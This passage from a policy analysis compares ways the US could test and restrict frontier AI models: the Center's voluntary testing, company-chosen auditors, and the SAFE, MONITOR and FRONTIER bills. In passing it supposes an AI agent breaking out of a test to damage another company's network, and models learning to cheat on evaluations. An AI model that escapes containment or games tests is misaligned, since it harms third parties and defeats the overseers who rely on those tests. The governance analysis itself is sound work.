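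These auditors might still see more than the Center does, because a company could show a contractor its training records without worrying that an export-control official would read them. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders cannot check for this if the findings stay private. A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar objection in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, before the accord. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

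On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked the task force to strengthen the government's own testers. In their letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators urged NIST to speed up its standards for advanced AI and the administration to give the Center enough money and expertise to keep pace. They also wanted the Center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national-security risks, with qualified private testers adding to that work.

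Those requests treat the Center's weakness as a shortage of money and skill, which officials could fix without changing its mandate. The senators addressed the letter to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presumably because they thought those two would decide. They did not address it to the commerce secretary, who oversees the Center.

### Three bills before Congress

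Congress could change the mandate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, the government would write the safety standards, and its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. That would give them deeper access than the Center is known to have had. The commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release.

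Developers could face civil penalties and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke out of a test and damaged another company's network, that company would have a much clearer route to sue the developer.

The draft would also make the Center responsible for much more than measurement. The Center could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Center would then have to decide how fast models may improve, because tests can only measure how fast they are improving.

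The secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If developers keep releasing models every six months, as Taylor describes, three more generations would come out before those measures applied. The text may also change. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

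Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day after the SAFE draft came out, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a license. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, overseen by a regulator in the Commerce Department that could keep a model off the market. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

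Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalizing what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress had called that existing practice licensing in all but name. A formal license could even be better for developers, because its conditions would be public and federal law would ordinarily let them ask a court to review a refusal.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest public history. In June 2026 House members released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have established the Center by law (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*) and had it certify the private verifiers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Seven weeks later Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By then the sponsors had moved the job of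 licensing verifiers from the Center to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would also write the rules and receive incident reports (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows it. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer may pay the auditor.

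The bill also requires a licensed verifier to assess "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The verifier judges whether a developer's framework, governance and handling of detected risks are good enough, meaning that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

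This definition addresses how much risk is too much, a question NIST has avoided. But a private verifier would have to apply it, and weighing a new medicine against a small chance of an epidemic is not a measurement. Each verifier would also propose its own benchmarks and methods for the under secretary to approve. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and if developers choose their own verifier, they have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

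The bill tries to deter leniency mainly by revoking a verifier's license if models it has verified turn out to fall short. The verifier keeps its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report flaws, and perhaps to protect themselves by reporting every trivial one. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its license for years before anything went wrong.

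The July text also lets the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to the bill-tracking service PRIA. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues find the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, which left SAFE, with one Republican sponsor, as the only bipartisan bill of the three in early December.

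Legislation could also reduce the government's current power. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already is.

### The arrangements compared

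The table describes the FRONTIER Act by its July text.

| Arrangement | Independence | Leverage | Cooperation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | White House can remove its head and stop reports | None of its own; other agencies may act | Voluntary, under threat of export controls | Early access and reduced safeguards, with few staff |
| UK institute | Answers to a minister, but reports on American models | None of its own | Voluntary | Similar access, more staff |
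| EU AI Office | Part of a political executive | Fines and restrictions | Compulsory, but barely tried | Can demand access, mainly once a model is on the market |
| Accord auditors | Company chooses them | Whatever the company accepts | On the company's terms | Whatever the company shows |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff; secretary decides | Blocked release, penalties, lawsuits | Compulsory | Work inside the company |
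| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers; Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Compulsory | Depends on the verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers must prove independence from industry | Emergency orders and penalties | Compulsory for large developers | Mostly how the company manages risk |

The entries in the leverage column closely match each tester's legal powers. A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot stop a release, whatever its budget, and neither can a standards agency without enforcement power. The entries in the other columns match legal powers much less closely. The British institute publishes results that the Center does not, and the EU office has the right to demand access but has not yet shown that it can test models in depth.

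Legally requiring developers to submit models for testing does not guarantee much testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Congress could therefore pass such a law and then weaken it every year by underfunding CAISI.

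### Splitting the work or joining it

The bills also differ on how many bodies should write the standard, test the model and decide what happens to it. SAFE would give nearly all of this work to the Commerce Department, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would have private organizations do the testing.

People who want to separate measurement from decision-making can argue that an agency that only measures has no decision to defend. For example, the Bureau of Standards could stand by its finding on AD-X2 even after the Post Office dropped its fraud order. Separation also keeps officials from judging their own standard, which Liu complained was a problem with the NSA's control of the benchmark. Congress has separated conflicting jobs before. It broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Center has a milder version of this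 conflict because it both tests American AI and promotes it abroad.

The best objection to splitting the work between bodies is that a finding can be delayed or dropped when one body passes it to another, much as NIST's work on voting machines and the smart grid stalled at the commissions that were supposed to adopt it. Even a short delay could matter a week before a model's release. Splitting the work also spreads scarce experts more thinly. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

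Much of the case for letting one agency both test models and halt their release is that an evaluator who has watched a model through its training understands the evidence better than an official who reads a summary. The evaluator also would not have to persuade a second agency to act, and voters and Congress would know which agency to blame.

But a tester that also approves models has a stake in the result. If it found a serious flaw in a model it had already approved, it would have to admit its own mistake. Companies would press it for quick approvals, and it might come to prefer tests that models pass. Engineers would also be more guarded with a tester who could stop their release. SAFE's embedded evaluators would partly make up for this, because they could see much of what the engineers didn't volunteer.

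Dividing the work between offices may not separate the roles much if the offices share a superior. The House Science Committee's bill would have the Center, inside NIST, "measure risks" and help companies and agencies exchange information. Combined with FRONTIER, it would assign measurement and regulation to separate offices, but both would answer to the commerce secretary, as NIST and the export bureau did in June.

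Two proposals would give this work to other institutions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory pre-release testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs national laboratories with secure facilities and weapons scientists, so it already has some of the expertise the Center has to borrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would instead have Commerce sponsor a separate, federally funded laboratory, because no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work.

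The proposed laboratory could be a good place for the slow research on testing methods that the Center is too busy to do. But the federation also wants it to support export controls. A developer that remembers what happened in June might hesitate to show its unreleased model to a laboratory that helps decide what the developer may sell abroad. Congress or Commerce could leave out the export control work and keep most of the laboratory's value.

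### A standards agency that can say no

NIST is still a standards agency even though it writes standards that bind federal agencies and can subpoena evidence after a building collapse. Neither power lets NIST decide what a private company may sell. The power to block a model would, and it would therefore exceed the role of a standards agency even if NIST rarely used it.

Binding authority would first change how the Center writes its methods. The Center can now revise a test as soon as a model learns to cheat on it. A binding rule ordinarily has to go through public notice and comment, as the July text of FRONTIER requires, and a company that loses under the rule can challenge it in court. These procedures would give developers fairness they lacked in June, but would also encourage NIST to favor tests that are easy to defend in court over open-ended searches for new dangers. Congress could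 reduce this problem by putting the duty to submit to testing in the binding rule and leaving the test itself in guidance that NIST can change quickly.

NIST could also lose some of the help that makes its standards good. Companies send engineers to its workshops and tell it about their failures partly because it does not punish them. They would be less open about flaws if another NIST office could delay their products. Congress recognized this risk when it kept regulators from using what companies tell NIST about infrastructure security. NIST's work on encryption and cybersecurity might suffer too, because some of the same companies help with it.

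The counterargument is that NIST could keep some of this cooperation even if it had the power to block models. Companies comment on proposed rules even when they dislike the regulator, and a developer would have a stronger reason to help write a standard that could block its model. Its engineers might be less frank, but more of them would take part. NIST's work on fuel pumps offers some support, since manufacturers help draft a handbook that inspectors then enforce against their products. But those inspectors work for the states, so the example better supports leaving the power to block models with another body.

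Congress could also give the Center power to demand models, records and testimony without letting it stop a release, much as it did for building investigations. That would remove the limit on what the Center can see and leave the decision to block a model to a regulator or the courts. Developers would still worry about who else reads the results, so the law would need to say when the Center may share them. If Congress wants the Center to block models, it could move the Center out of NIST. That would keep the rest of NIST out of enforcement, but the Center would lose easy access to NIST's measurement experts.
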